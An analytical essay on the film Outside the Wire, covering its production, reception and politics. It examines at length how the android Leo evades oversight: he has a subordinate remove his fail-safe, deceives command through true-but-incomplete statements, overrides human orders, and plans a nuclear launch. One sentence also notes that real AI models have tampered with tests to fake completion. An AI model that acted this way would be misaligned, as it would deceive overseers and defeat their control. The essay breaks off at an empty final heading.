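# Outside the Wire (2021): the android officer's plan, the film's view of robotic war, and its reception

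## The story and how the film was made

*Outside the Wire* is an American science fiction action film, a little under two hours long, that Netflix released on 15 January 2021. Its Swedish director, Mikael Håfström, had previously made mostly horror films and thrillers, including *1408* and *Escape Plan*. The story follows two American officers in Ukraine in 2036, during a civil war. Damson Idris plays Lieutenant Thomas Harp, a drone pilot who has been flying armed, uncrewed aircraft from Nevada. Anthony Mackie plays his superior in the field, Captain Leo, who is secretly an android, a robot that looks and behaves like a human. Emily Beecham plays Sofiya, a resistance leader who runs an orphanage; Michael Kelly plays Colonel Eckhart, the commander of the American camp; and Pilou Asbæk plays Victor Koval, a pro-Russian warlord.

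The title is a military phrase that the characters use often. What to Watch's *Outside the Wire review* explains that everything beyond the barbed wire around a base counts as hostile territory. The film calls its mechanical robot soldiers Gumps, officially G.U.M.P.s. Both the American and the Russian-backed side have them, and nobody could mistake one for a person. According to TV Tropes, a fan-edited catalogue of plot devices, American Gumps have roughly human proportions, while the Russian ones are walking gun platforms on two or four legs.

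### The plot

The film opens with an ambush in Ukraine, where the United States has sent peacekeepers after a failed UN intervention. Forty Marines, supported by Gumps, are under fire. In *Digitaler Humanismus. Outside the Wire*, Thomas Wilke (2021) identifies three readings of this moment. The officer on the ground wants to leave nobody behind. Harp, eating gummy bears in Nevada, sees a threat to the whole unit on his screen, but his superior doesn't see it and refuses permission to fire. Harp fires anyway, and his missile kills two Marines and saves the other thirty-eight.

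After a hearing, the military sends Harp to Camp Nathaniel, the American base in Ukraine, where Eckhart tells him the ethics panel was only a public relations team. Harp's new superior is Leo, who asked for him by name. The two leave the base under cover of delivering vaccines to a refugee camp, but their real task is to stop Koval from getting the launch codes for Cold War nuclear missiles.

On the way, Leo and Harp reach a stand-off between Marines and armed locals over an aid truck. A Gump shoots a man who threw a rock. Leo ends the stand-off by giving the cargo away, but insurgents then attack everyone. He and Harp continue on foot. At the camp, a gunman kills several civilians, and Leo tortures him for information and leaves him to a mob. Sofiya takes Leo and Harp to an arms dealer who knows which bank vault holds the codes.

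Koval's forces meet Harp and Leo at the bank. Harp pulls some civilians out of the crossfire while Leo takes the codes. Koval isn't there, but Harp reports that he is, on Leo's instruction. Eckhart then calls in a drone strike that destroys the bank and several other buildings. Command now believes that Koval is dead and Leo has been destroyed.

Leo has survived, and the military can no longer control him because Harp earlier cut a tracking device from his back, without knowing what removing it would allow. Leo tells Harp that he has his own plans for the codes, chokes him unconscious and leaves him at the roadside, where Sofiya's men pick him up. Leo then meets Koval, who refuses him access to a silo hidden in a disused power plant, and kills him. Harp realises that Leo means to fire on the United States, warns Eckhart and volunteers to go in. He disables Leo, but Leo has already begun the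 launch, which he hopes will end both America's wars and the android program. Harp escapes, and Corporal Mandy Bale, another drone pilot, bombs the plant with Leo inside. Eckhart praises Harp, who then goes home.

Published summaries disagree on some of these events. Looper's *The Ending Of Outside The Wire Explained* and Wilke both describe one missile in the silo, while other accounts have Leo starting the launch of four. No missile leaves the silo in any of them. On TV Tropes, Sofiya knew of Leo's plan and welcomes it because she has seen how little Ukrainian deaths troubled the Americans. In other accounts, she seems to understand the plan only when Harp tells her. The TV Tropes page also mistakenly calls Harp "Michael", so it may be unreliable on details. Kristin Smith's review for the family-advice site Plugged In says Harp learns on the journey that drone strikes, including his own,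 orphaned most of the children he meets. The shorter summaries omit this.

### Script, producers and cast

Rob Yescombe, who wrote the story and shares the script credit with Rowan Athale, previously wrote video games. According to a profile in Screen Daily, he studied fine art in London, wrote comedy sketches for Indian cable television, and then found work at a British games company that needed a writer for a $30 million project. Few writers specialised in games at the time, and he thinks he was lucky to get in. Military.com's *'Outside the Wire' Asks What Happens to a Drone Operator* lists *Farpoint*, *Rambo: The Video Game* and the *Crysis* series among his credits. *Outside the Wire* was his first screenplay, and the British producer Ben Pugh bought an option to develop it into a film.

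Yescombe later worked as an action consultant on *Fast X*, a job he described to Screen Daily as designing rules that would create interesting conditions for the characters. He was talking about a different film, but he may have taken a similar approach to Leo, whose options depend on exactly what his programming permits.

Håfström got the script from a friend who was one of the producers, and he had known it for some time before the project moved forward. He said in Bleeding Cool's *Outside the Wire – Director Mikael Håfström Talks Cast, Trying Sci-Fi* that the film came together quickly once Mackie and Netflix were both interested. The near-future setting appealed to him because he had never made a futuristic film.

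UPI (2019) reported on 8 June 2019 that Mackie would star in the film and produce it. Netflix's announcement described a drone pilot who enters a militarised zone and finds himself working for an android officer, who must locate a doomsday device before the insurgents do. Mackie's fellow producers included Pugh and Erica Steinberg of the London company 42, Brian Kavanaugh-Jones of Automatik in Los Angeles, and Jason Spire, who had managed Mackie since the actor left drama school. In *Netflix sci-fi feature to film in Budapest*, Daniels (2019) relied on a report in the trade paper Deadline and wrongly said that Mackie would play the drone pilot. Daniels also named Arash Amel as one of three screenwriters; the finished film credits Amel as a producer.

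Idris and Beecham joined in July. Netflix's *Damson Idris and Emily Beecham Join Anthony Mackie in "Outside the Wire"* billed Idris as co-lead and noted that Beecham had just won the best actress award at Cannes for *Little Joe*. Kelly and Asbæk signed on later. Idris told the entertainment site CBR that when Kelly landed in Budapest, he proposed meeting in the hotel lobby to go over the script and improve it.

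The script did not originally specify any character's race. Håfström explained in SYFY WIRE's *Netflix's 'Outside the Wire' director says Boston Dynamics' dancing robots were 'a big inspiration'* that this changed after Mackie joined, and that he auditioned actors of several backgrounds for Harp before a Skype call convinced him to cast Idris. In the film, Leo asks Harp why the Pentagon would give its android a Black man's face instead of a blond, blue-eyed one, then says that a Black face conveys neutrality abroad. Mackie has defended this reasoning, saying that people outside the United States do not assume on sight that a Black man is American.

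### Eight weeks around Budapest

Daniels reported a plan to shoot on location in Budapest for eight weeks from early August 2019. Idris remembers the shoot lasting about nine. Hungary offered producers a 30 per cent tax rebate, two large studios and plenty of experienced crew. *Blade Runner 2049* and *Dune* had gone there for much the same reasons.

It also has many large, derelict buildings, and Håfström used a lot of them. Atlas of Wonders' *Where was Outside the Wire filmed?* (2021) lists the locations scene by scene. Harp first meets Leo in the Art Deco control room of the Kelenföld power station, which closed in 2006, and the station's exterior serves as the American base. The aid-truck stand-off takes place at Kiskunlacháza, on a former Soviet airbase that once housed nuclear squadrons and is now a racing circuit. A shed full of rotting century-old locomotives became the refugee encampment.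 Leo meets Koval in a church left unfinished partly because of the Second World War, and a coal-fired power plant near Visonta stands in for the missile complex.

Håfström told SYFY WIRE that finding a location for the bank took a long time, and that the script then needed rewriting to suit the vault he had chosen. The crew put up the gates of a fictional investment house at a street corner in Budapest's seventh district, where a Google Street View car photographed them in August 2019. The hall behind the gates is across town in the old Stock Exchange Palace, which has been empty since 2009. The gates probably explain why Idris told CBR "We built that bank!" even though Håfström shot most of the sequence inside an existing building.

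### Putting the Gumps into the picture

There were no working Gumps on set. For the bank sequence, Håfström used motion-capture performers, whose movements a computer records so that animators can transfer them to a digital figure, and the visual effects team later replaced the performers with robots. In some shots Idris had only a metal pole with a tennis ball on it to act against, as he described it to CBR, and he had to keep asking the effects crew how tall and wide the finished machine would be and where to look. A pole is enough when an actor only needs a point to look at, because the performer's role is to supply the way a robot walks and fights.

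Much of the gunfire was also added after filming. The effects company Atomic Arts says it contributed muzzle flashes, bullet and blood hits, tracers and similar effects to 418 shots. But there was loud gunfire on set as well, which Idris has called the loudest thing he ever experienced.

The designers of the Gumps started from existing machines and asked what a military version might look like in ten or fifteen years. Håfström confirmed to SYFY WIRE that the robots of Boston Dynamics, an American company known for walking machines with two or four legs, were a big visual inspiration, and he mentioned "that dancing video". He almost certainly didn't mean that the dance itself shaped the design, since the video widely shared in January 2021 had gone online only at the end of December 2020, more than a year after filming. But the company's robots had been familiar for years, and the resemblance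 is easy to see in the build of the American Gumps and in the robot dogs that accompany the troops.

For most of the film, Leo simply looks like Mackie. When his body does show, it had to look artificial without resembling other screen robots. ComicBook.com's *Outside The Wire Director Reveals How He Turned Anthony Mackie Into A Cyborg* (2021) reprinted remarks in which Håfström said he had lost count of the versions of Leo's interior the team tried before finding one that was interesting and not overdone.

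### Mackie, Idris and *Training Day*

Mackie had to create the rest of the illusion through his performance. He was already fit, as he was between physical roles in the series *Altered Carbon* and *The Falcon and the Winter Soldier*, but Leo had to move differently. In The Knockturnal's *Anthony Mackie & Damson Idris Discuss Their Futuristic New Netflix Film*, he says that he practised tai chi, yoga and jiu-jitsu and wanted a "staccato approach to movement instead of the fluid approach", meaning that each motion stops cleanly before the next one starts. The reviewer for What to Watch noticed something similar in his voice, which runs a beat slower than expected. Mackie also says he did 90 to 95 per cent of his stunts and lobbied for harder ones, arguing that if Leo can survive a jump off a building, he should make one. Håfström agrees that Mackie rarely needed the stuntman.

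Idris chose not to prepare physically for the role because Harp sits in a chair all day. He wanted Harp to hold a gun badly and get a stitch when he ran, and he pitched his voice higher than usual to make the pilot a little nerdy. He watched interviews with Air Force pilots and two earlier films about drone warfare, *Eye in the Sky* and *Good Kill*, to understand Harp's state of mind.

Both men had *Training Day* (2001) in mind for the pairing. In that film, Denzel Washington plays a corrupt Los Angeles detective who takes a new recruit, played by Ethan Hawke, out for a day's trial. He charms the younger man and lectures him on how the world works while using him. Isaac Feldberg, in *Anthony Mackie is the leading man we need*, reports that Idris recalled Mackie always comparing the script to *Training Day* with a science fiction element, and that Mackie himself called it "100 percent Training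 Day". The comparison affected the casting. Mackie said, "If I'm going to play Denzel, I've got to find my Hawke," and he pushed for Idris because he saw in him an innocence he could play against.

Much of the plot follows that pattern, including the older man's habit of putting his junior in situations where breaking the rules looks like the decent thing to do. But the two men have different motives. Washington's detective needs money to pay off gangsters, while Leo gains nothing for himself and expects his plan to end the program that made him.

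## Leo's plan and whether it makes sense

Leo starts the mission with a fail-safe that keeps him under military control, and his superiors can track him. He needs to get rid of both before he can go near a missile. Harp gives him most of the help he needs, but doesn't understand Leo's purpose until the bank has been destroyed.

### How Leo gets free

Leo's first step is to choose Harp. According to Tribute Movies' *Outside the Wire (Netflix)*, he feels the pilot can think outside the box. Wilke points to a later scene in which Leo explains that he wanted someone who had been willing to sacrifice a few lives to save a larger number. Harp is also in disgrace and new to ground combat, so he has good reason to obey his captain.

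Leo begins his first meeting with Harp by snubbing him. *Android Paranoia* (Anderson, 2021) recounts that Leo won't let Harp speak until Ella Fitzgerald and Louis Armstrong's recording of "Stars Fell on Alabama" has finished. Leo then impresses Harp with how much he knows about him and, almost at once, asks whether Harp trusts him. Harp says yes, but Wilke notes that viewers can't tell whether Leo has persuaded him or Harp is just answering a superior. Later Leo teases Harp about a nickname on the back of his girlfriend's photograph, as a friend might, but when Harp asks if they are partners, Leo reminds him of their ranks.

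Leo is also open with Harp about what he is. He makes his torso transparent so that Harp can see the machinery, and warns that he will send Harp home if shock or distrust gets in the way. He says his programming gives him "the ability to break the rules", a line that VODzilla.co's *Netflix UK film review* highlights. In Wilke's account, Leo adds that he merely simulates a human so that he can do his job, and that in extreme situations he can act of his own will. Wilke finds this last part explosive. To break a rule on purpose, a machine has to know the rule's limits and be pursuing some goal.

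So Harp has had fair warning. According to TV Tropes, Leo cannot lie, so he would have to deceive people through careful phrasing and omission. His statements about himself are true but incomplete, and their truth makes the omissions harder to notice.

Leo then gets Harp to remove his fail-safe. He says that he can't work with eyes on him, and Harp agrees to give his captain some privacy by taking out what he believes is a tracker. The University of Bergen's machine vision database describes the device as an inhibitor of sorts, the last thing that made Leo controllable. Screen Rant's *Outside The Wire Ending Explained* (2021) calls it a tracker and control chip.

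At the bank, Leo wants command to believe that Koval is inside. On TV Tropes' reading, he can't report this himself because it isn't true, so he orders Harp to "tell them Koval's here with the codes". Harp believes this and passes it on. After the drone strike, command thinks Leo has been destroyed and has no reason to search for him.

Harp becomes suspicious only at this point. He asks what Leo is using him for and orders him back to base, warning that refusing would breach Leo's moral guidelines. Leo asks who gave Harp permission for anything he has done, since each of them has been following the other. He then cites the override rule, which lets him disregard an order from a human whose judgment is impaired, and says Harp's has been impaired for the entire mission.

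### Who supervises whom

In theory, Leo and Harp supervise each other. Leo outranks Harp and directs the mission, while Harp is the human whose consent should keep Leo within limits. But Harp removes the fail-safe because Leo, as his captain, tells him to, and Leo can then treat the removal as something a human approved. The report about Koval works in the same way. Nobody else checks either of them, because Eckhart relies on what Harp tells him.

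The override rule makes matters worse, since Leo decides when it applies. He also helps create the evidence for applying it. TV Tropes describes him repeatedly putting Harp in situations where disobeying orders seems right, and each such choice then counts as a sign of impaired judgment. Harp doesn't point out that if his judgment was impaired throughout, it was also impaired when he agreed to remove the fail-safe. That agreement would then be worthless, yet Leo accepts it and dismisses Harp's judgment when Harp later refuses him.

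Wilke sees a role reversal here, with a machine telling a human that the human isn't fit to decide. Wilke regards the exchange as a strategic move, although Leo appears simply to have the better argument.

The film doesn't fully explain how Leo is controlled. Film Threat's reviewer hoped for an explanation of his many rules and found the one given too little, too late. It isn't obvious why an android without a fail-safe still needs a rule that excuses him from obeying. Perhaps the fail-safe let the military stop him from outside, while the rule governs what he can bring himself to do.

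The idea behind the rule has some merit. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* makes a similar case about real weapons, arguing that a person's power to override a machine is not a reliable basis for life-and-death decisions if stress, fatigue or incomplete perception shape that person's intuition. Harp, who is under fire for the first time, fits this description well. But a designer who accepted this argument would still want someone other than the machine to judge when the human had become unfit.

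### Why Leo wants to fire the missiles

In dialogue that Looper quotes, Leo tells Harp in the silo, "I have to destroy the monster." He names himself, his creator and the United States, and calls himself "the face of never-ending war". The speech is brief, and the plan sounds more convincing when its steps are filled in.

The first step is that a government that sends machines loses fewer of its own people, so it has less reason to avoid a war or to end one. Screen Rant takes the film to be warning that wars go on endlessly because the people fighting them are not the ones in danger. Leo would make the problem much worse than the Gumps do, because he can negotiate and plan as well as shoot. Rival states would also want their own androids. The fan blog El Sabanero X compares this to the race for the atomic bomb and the smaller wars that came with it.

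The military has no ordinary reason to stop the programme because, as far as it can tell, Leo works. Armies don't usually scrap a weapon for being too effective, so Leo needs the programme to fail so badly that no one will want to restart it. Den of Geek's *Does the Outside the Wire Ending Set Up a Sequel?* also interprets the launch as proof that fielding an artificial being like Leo could be catastrophic. The failure has to happen in America because Americans have put up with deaths in Ukraine for years. Leo has to cause it himself, since a strike by Koval would prove nothing about androids.

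Leo has thought his plan through and is not malfunctioning. Mackie told Feldberg that Leo realises he is inside the machine and must choose whether to go along with it or fight it. Leo also expects to die, so he can't be accused of self-interest.

However, Leo has two aims, and his plan could achieve one without the other. He wants to end the android programme and to teach the United States a lesson about its wars in general. After a nuclear strike, the country could abandon androids but be much angrier than before and still go to war with human soldiers and drones.

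Harp replies, "Humans could learn to do better," and calls this the greater good. Speed's *Human after all* (2023) describes a narrower plea, that humanity must learn to design better AI. Looper complains that Harp offers no solution and moves the blame from the American military to people in general. The complaint is fair, because Harp names no reform and gives Leo no reason to expect one.

But the reply exposes a difficulty for Leo. Movieguide, a Christian review site, understands him to believe that humanity can't learn from its mistakes, including the mistake of building him. If so, a nuclear strike won't teach it anything either. Leo could answer that people do learn, but only from disasters that happen to them. He would then have to show that nothing smaller than a nuclear strike would work. Harp changed his mind within a few days, even though nobody bombed his home. Harp also doesn't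 need to be certain about humanity, because someone can still act later if he is wrong, while nobody can undo a nuclear strike.

### Two Marines and several million people

Leo thinks Harp of all people should accept his reasoning. At his hearing, Harp defended the missile strike by saying, "There were 40 men on the ground, and I saved 38." Leo approves of that decision, and Speed adds that he had more data about the incident than either the troops or the senior officers. The Bergen database describes Leo's launch as an imitation of Harp's choice, because both sacrifice some people to save many.

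A simple test applies to both. If a strike kills *D* people and has a probability *p* of preventing *M* deaths, it saves lives on balance only if *p* × *M* is greater than *D*. For Harp, *D* is 2 and *M* is 38, so his strike passes if there was more than about a 5 per cent chance that the other thirty-eight would otherwise die. If counting lives is the right way to decide, he could have been quite unsure of what he saw on the screen and still have been right to fire.

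The numbers for Leo's plan have to be invented. The characters speak of millions of deaths, so let *D* be 5 million, and suppose that a world with android armies would lose 20 million more people than a world without them. Leo then needs better than a 25 per cent chance of success. The table starts with a 30 per cent chance and then adds some complications, each on top of the ones above it.

| Hypothetical assumption | Chance of success | Expected deaths prevented | Expected deaths caused |
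|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The strike kills 5 million people | 30% | 6 million | 5 million |
| There is a 50% chance that Washington blames Russia and misses the lesson | 15% | 3 million | 5 million |
| If it blames Russia, it retaliates and 10 million more people die | 15% | 3 million | 10 million |
| Even if the lesson gets through, there is a 50% chance that someone rebuilds the programme | 7.5% | 1.5 million | 10 million |

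The plan could pass again with a larger *M*, and Leo may believe that endless war would kill far more than 20 million people. But the argument then depends almost entirely on his forecast, and he gives Harp no figures.

Russia could easily be blamed by mistake, because the missiles are left over from the Cold War and the man known to be hunting for them had Russian backing. Looper notes that hardly anyone knows Leo exists and that he leaves no manifesto and tells no journalist, so the launch would have looked like a Russian attack and made the war worse. Carnegie Endowment (2025) discusses the pressure to respond in an article about another film, in which a missile of unknown origin is heading for the United States. It argues that a president would gain nothing by firing back before anyone had established who launched the missile, but that the American response protocol pushes a president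 towards a quick decision.

The secrecy matters less for Leo's narrower aim of ending the android programme. The few people in charge could cancel it without telling the public, if they knew that Leo was responsible. They learn this only because Harp warns Eckhart.

Even officials who knew everything might not draw the conclusion Leo wants. They could decide that the fail-safe was too easy to remove and build the next android with a better one. Screen Rant notes that the credits appear to show many more androids in production, and Den of Geek raises the possibility that others like Leo already exist.

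El Sabanero X suggests, more charitably, that Leo predicted Harp's actions and meant him to stop the launch just in time. This would make the plan much better, because fright alone would achieve its aim and *D* would be close to zero. It might also explain why Leo twice has the chance to kill Harp and doesn't. But nothing in the dialogue from the silo supports the theory, and TV Tropes has a simpler explanation for why Leo spares Harp, which is that he can't bring himself to kill him. Harp does stop the launch just in time, but if Screen Rant is right about the credits, that wasn't enough to end the programme.

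### Does the plan fit Leo's character?

Lauren Miles (2021) argues in *Outside the Wire – Why Captain Leo's Motivations Don't Make Sense* that Leo would never have chosen this plan. He is the one character who sees from the start that the American treatment of civilians is wrong. At the aid truck he walks unarmed towards people with guns, and when Harp calls the locals violent, he explains that they are poor and have little access to food or medicine. His support for Sofiya's cause seems sincere. Miles finds it hard to believe that such a character would kill a great many innocent people, and thinks the plan makes him no better than the military and the terrorists.

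The obvious reply is that Leo cares about civilians but has believed all along that it is right to sacrifice some people for a larger number. He told Harp as much when he explained why he had chosen him. Wilke argues that the film turns Harp's decision in the opening battle into Leo's own motive, to the point of self-sacrifice, although it never shows how Leo got from one to the other. Leo also isn't always gentle before the launch, as his treatment of the gunman at the refugee camp shows.

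This makes Leo more consistent than Miles allows, but his position is still strange. In their first conversation, Leo asks Harp about collateral damage and calls him a cold motherfucker for treating the dead as a number without names. He even suggests that humans may not be emotional enough. By the end, he is defending the deaths of millions of people whose names he doesn't know either. Perhaps Leo wanted Harp to learn that someone can accept such a calculation and still feel the loss of the people who die, but the film gives Leo very little time to show this.

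Miles also proposes attacking the military base where Leo was stationed instead, which she reasons would punish the people responsible for the destruction in Ukraine. This plan would also do much better on Leo's own terms. If the attack killed 1,000 people, and *M* were still 20 million, it would need only a 1 in 20,000 chance of success to pass the test. Leo might object that the Pentagon would accept the loss of a base as one more casualty of the war. But he could also have revealed himself to the press without killing anyone, and his transparent torso would have made a strong impression.

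Leo never tells Harp why the less deadly options would fail. This is a serious gap in his reasoning, because someone who judges actions by their results has to compare a plan with the alternatives, not just with doing nothing.

### The trolley problem and Harp's first choice

Speed connects the story to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people. You can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. Harp faces a similar choice in the opening battle, and Leo faces it again in the silo with far more people on both tracks. Speed observes that the second version puts American viewers among the people on the tracks. He concludes that the screenwriters leave the responsible development of AI up to the viewer.

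The comparison explains why Leo expects Harp to agree with him. But in the thought experiment everybody knows what the lever does, while the result of Leo's nuclear strike depends on whether politicians and generals respond as he hopes. In the test above, *p* is 1 for the trolley and could be close to zero for Leo's plan.

The two cases also differ in who dies. Harp believed the whole unit was in danger, so the two Marines might well have died if he had done nothing. The people in American cities were in no such danger until Leo created it. Someone could therefore consistently defend Harp's missile strike and condemn Leo's plan by arguing that choosing whom to save within a threatened group is different from killing bystanders to influence a government.

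Harp never says anything like this. Wilke describes the last argument as a conflict between judging acts by their results and holding that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. Harp starts with the first view, sees where it leads when Leo follows it without wavering, and ends up with the second. But Wilke thinks the excitement of saving the world hides an unsolved problem, because the film never returns to Harp's decision to fire the missile that killed the two Marines, which got him sent to Ukraine. It doesn't justify that decision or have Harp conclude that it was wrong.

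Harp's last mission doesn't settle the matter either. He goes into a plant that his own side is about to bomb, and Miles describes him as willing to sacrifice himself to stop the attack. Risking one life to save millions is still the kind of calculation he made in Nevada, but because the life is now his own, the choice can be justified under both ethics.

Leo's designers gave him permission to disobey, and he uses it for a political aim that he has thought about and can defend. Real AI models have caused their developers less dramatic trouble. Without needing a theory of war or a rule about impaired humans, they have repeatedly been caught tampering with the tests meant to check their work, so that a task looks finished when it isn't.

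## Whether the film argues against robotic and remote war

Leo intends his launch as a protest against letting machines fight wars. But he is the villain and Harp stops him, so viewers can't assume the filmmakers share his opinion.

Håfström thinks of the film as a protest of sorts. He told SYFY WIRE that he liked how the story starts as an action movie and gradually becomes anti-war. In the same interview he said that Harp never gets a big fight scene, although Idris often joked about wanting one, because it would have made no sense for a longtime drone pilot to become an action hero in a few days. This restraint suits an anti-war film, but it applies only to Harp. Leo fights constantly, and Håfström called the bank vault sequence fun.

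Wilke sees a more conventional war film and places it among recent American productions that justify military operations abroad, such as *American Sniper*, *Lone Survivor*, *13 Hours* and *Sand Castle*, the last of which also came from the London company 42. As Wilke describes the plot, the reasons for the war stay unclear and don't matter. American troops appear as fighters for peace, the UN plays no role, and the film gives no reason for the warlord's ruthlessness beyond his being a warlord. The camp is orderly but surrounded by ruins and misery, and it falls to the Americans to put things right. At the end Harp saves the United States, which in the story's logic amounts to saving the world, and goes home a hero with his reputation restored, while the foreign dead remain anonymous.

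The two men are partly talking about different things. A film can condemn how an army fights and still take for granted that it should be there. *Outside the Wire* deals much more with pilots who kill from a distance and robots that shoot without human approval than with whether the Americans should be in Ukraine.

### Harp at his screen

Harp eats gummy bears while forty Marines fight for their lives on his monitor. Wilke finds this distance very striking. The battle looks more like a computer game than something that could hurt anyone, and the pilots can't feel the danger the Marines are in. The camera then pulls back to show closed metal containers in the Nevada desert, with no outward sign of what people are doing inside.

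At the hearing, the panel asks Harp whether he has ever witnessed mass casualties except from behind his screen. The military has more practical reasons for sending him to Ukraine, though the question sounds like a moral objection to remote killing. Eckhart tells him that he should be in prison for the two dead Marines, and that somebody decided his training was worth more than their lives. The military will keep a pilot if Harp survives, and can use him as a warning to the others if he doesn't. His superiors are also calculating what lives are worth, and they have less excuse than Harp, who was at least trying to save people.

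Harp thinks in a similar way. When Leo asks him about collateral damage, he ignores the question and says his hours on missions are what count.

In Ukraine, Harp sees what a drone missile does to the people near it. Wilke describes lingering takes and close-ups of Harp's horror, with melodramatic music. The Spool's *"Outside the Wire" is a droning, ideologically confused sci-fi thriller* says the film overemphasizes this lesson a little, especially in a late montage. Jos Joseph, a Marine veteran who served in Iraq, was more impressed. In We Are The Mighty's *'Outside the Wire' will bring you inside combat of the future*, he says he doubted that anyone would take a drone pilot on such a mission until the film explained why. He praises the film for confronting Harp several times with the results of decisions he had made coldly and analytically.

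These scenes partly address Wilke's complaint, since the dead are no longer shapes on a monitor. But the scenes are mainly about how seeing the dead affects Harp, and the victims still have no names. Leo had rebuked Harp for thinking of the dead this way.

Military.com's *'Outside the Wire' Asks What Happens to a Drone Operator* raises the harder question of whether combat experience would improve a pilot's decisions or remove the emotional distance that makes drones so effective. Håfström's film goes further than *Good Kill* and *Eye in the Sky* by putting the operator on the battlefield, so it should be able to suggest an answer.

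The film's events don't favour closeness as clearly as its music does. In the opening battle, the officer on the ground wants to leave nobody behind, and Harp's distance may have helped him act on a danger to the whole unit. If he had known the two Marines personally, he might have waited too long. At the bank, Harp is close to the target, but he wrongly tells command that Koval is there. Being present doesn't give him better information, because he gets it from Leo.

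Being near the fighting changes which deaths Harp thinks about. In Nevada he counted Marines, and in Ukraine he begins to think about civilians as well. A pilot who had been through this might fire less readily near people's homes, which would be an improvement, but might also hesitate when soldiers needed help quickly. Which effect matters more depends on the mistakes the pilot was making before. The remedy also doesn't fit Harp's offence. The military sent him to Ukraine for killing two Marines and disobeying an order, but the posting shows him what missiles do to civilians.

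### The man who threw a rock

In the film, human pilots fire the drones' weapons, while the Gumps can shoot without anyone's approval. The stand-off at the aid truck, where a Gump shoots a man who threw a rock, shows how this can go wrong.

A rock can injure someone, so the Gump is responding to a real threat. But its response is far out of proportion, and it is bad tactics because it leaves the Marines facing an armed crowd that has just watched a neighbour die. Leo understands that the crowd wants what is in the truck, and he negotiates a deal. Insurgents attack soon afterwards, but they had no part in the deal, so their attack doesn't make it a mistake.

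The scene is weak evidence against robots, however, because Leo is a robot too and handles the crowd better than any human there. Wilke notes that Leo talks down about the Gumps as mere artificial intelligence. When Harp asks whether he is an AI, Leo answers that phones and Gumps are AI, whereas he is a top-secret prototype. Taken alone, this part of the film could suggest that the Marines need fewer Gumps and more androids like Leo.

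The rest of the plot is a reply to that general. Leo can calm a crowd because he understands what people want and can depart from the obvious response, but the same abilities let him deceive Harp and form a policy of his own. So the military can't safely send its cruder robots into a crowd, and Leo is too independent to be trusted near a missile. This is a better argument against autonomous weapons than the shooting alone, because it still applies if the machines become more intelligent.

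### The Gumps at the bank

The fullest analysis of the bank scene is *Fiction and Consequences*, published in The Diplomat in January 2021. The magazine's *FICINT* page lists Jacob Parakilas as the author.

On the steps of the bank, a squad of American Gumps faces Russian-backed militiamen who have hostages and robots of their own. Harp tries to calm the situation and begs the Gumps not to fire first. But one Gump gets an open shot at the militia's leader and fires without warning. Most of the hostages die in the battle that follows.

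Parakilas points out that the Gumps work well as a unit and seem to have some way of telling fighters from civilians. But they communicate only menace to the hostage takers, which rules out any real chance of a peaceful end. Once the shooting starts, being able to recognise hostages does little to keep them out of the crossfire.

At the aid truck, a Gump chooses a target that no sensible soldier would choose. The militia leader is a much more reasonable target, and a human marksman might have shot him too. But a human could have listened to Harp, understood what he was trying to do and waited. Harp can't make the robots wait, even though he is an American officer and they are American robots. Better sensors wouldn't solve this problem, because a Gump that never mistook a civilian for a fighter could still start a battle that killed the hostages.

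Parakilas suggests that viewers could take the gap between the Gumps' skill and their wider failure as an indictment of a military establishment that relies on automation and overwhelming firepower to solve every problem. He thinks the film's muddled politics obscure this message. He also notes that the human commanders show little concern for collateral damage either, which makes it harder to blame automation alone. A human approves the later drone strike on the bank, and it still destroys several buildings to kill a man who isn't there.

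Parakilas blames some of the plot's incoherence on the film's poor grasp of military command, robotics and nuclear weapons. He doesn't list the errors, but a likely example, from Military.com, is that the Soviet weapons still work after fifty years without maintenance. But he finds the film's guesses about the Gumps' appearance, their battlefield roles and the mostly unhappy reactions of human soldiers reasonable. The errors also weaken the missile plot more than they weaken the bank scene, which only requires robots that can shoot and can't negotiate.

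Parakilas gives two reasons for taking such a film seriously. As military robots become more common, stories about them are becoming less like distant science fiction and more like realistic thrillers, and defence analysts can learn which ideas have spread from policy papers to people who would never read one. His more important reason is that films influence how people imagine war. In the United States, the distance is growing between military families and everyone else. China, Russia and most other major powers are also moving towards smaller, more professional and more automated forces. Political leaders are less and less likely to have seen combat, so they too will rely more on drama for their picture of it. He therefore wants to encourage popular films with a more complicated message than that overwhelming firepower wins, even when the films aren't especially good.

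This is a sensible reason to pay attention to the bank scene, but viewers who learn about war from *Outside the Wire* will also see the film's ending.

### The drone strike that saves the day

The film ends with a successful drone strike. Bale's attack on the power plant closely resembles the one on the bank. In both, a remote weapon destroys a building because of what Harp has reported, but this time his report is true. A viewer could reasonably conclude that remote strikes are fine as long as the information is good, which is a defence of drones.

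The Spool's critic concludes that the film never settles on a position. The critic says its treatment of war barely gets beyond "drones bad", an opinion the critic shares but wants argued with more nuance, and that too many false clues about Leo's real nature confuse the moral. The critic would have preferred Leo to remain a clear metaphor for the impersonal destruction that combat drones cause. Leo would be an odd metaphor for a drone, though, because he deals with people face to face.

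The ending is less contradictory than it first appears, because someone can object to the routine use of drones and still want one available when a nuclear missile is about to launch. The emergency also exists only because the military built Leo and lost control of him. Wilke nevertheless thinks the ending's reassurance weakens the film's warning. He sees in it the old myth that people can master whatever they invent, and that the world will survive whatever damage occurs along the way.

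*Outside the Wire* is much weaker as a film against war in general. Leo gives its clearest anti-war speech while he is trying to kill millions of people, so viewers can easily reject the speech along with the plan. Harp doesn't find a better way to make the same case. His time in Ukraine changes how he feels about killing from a distance, but he doesn't turn against the American mission. Håfström's description fits the scenes of robots and missiles better than the story as a whole.

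Wilke makes the film sound more approving than it is. Its American officers hold an ethics hearing for show and bomb part of a city on one man's word. Joseph, who liked the film, calls the mission peacekeeping in name only. If the filmmakers had simply wanted to justify the operation, they would have given it better commanders. But Wilke is right that the film treats the deaths of Americans, but not of Ukrainians, as an emergency. The mission goes on after Ukrainian civilians die at the aid truck, the refugee camp and the bank, and Harp becomes a hero only when American cities are threatened.

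### The real rules in 2026

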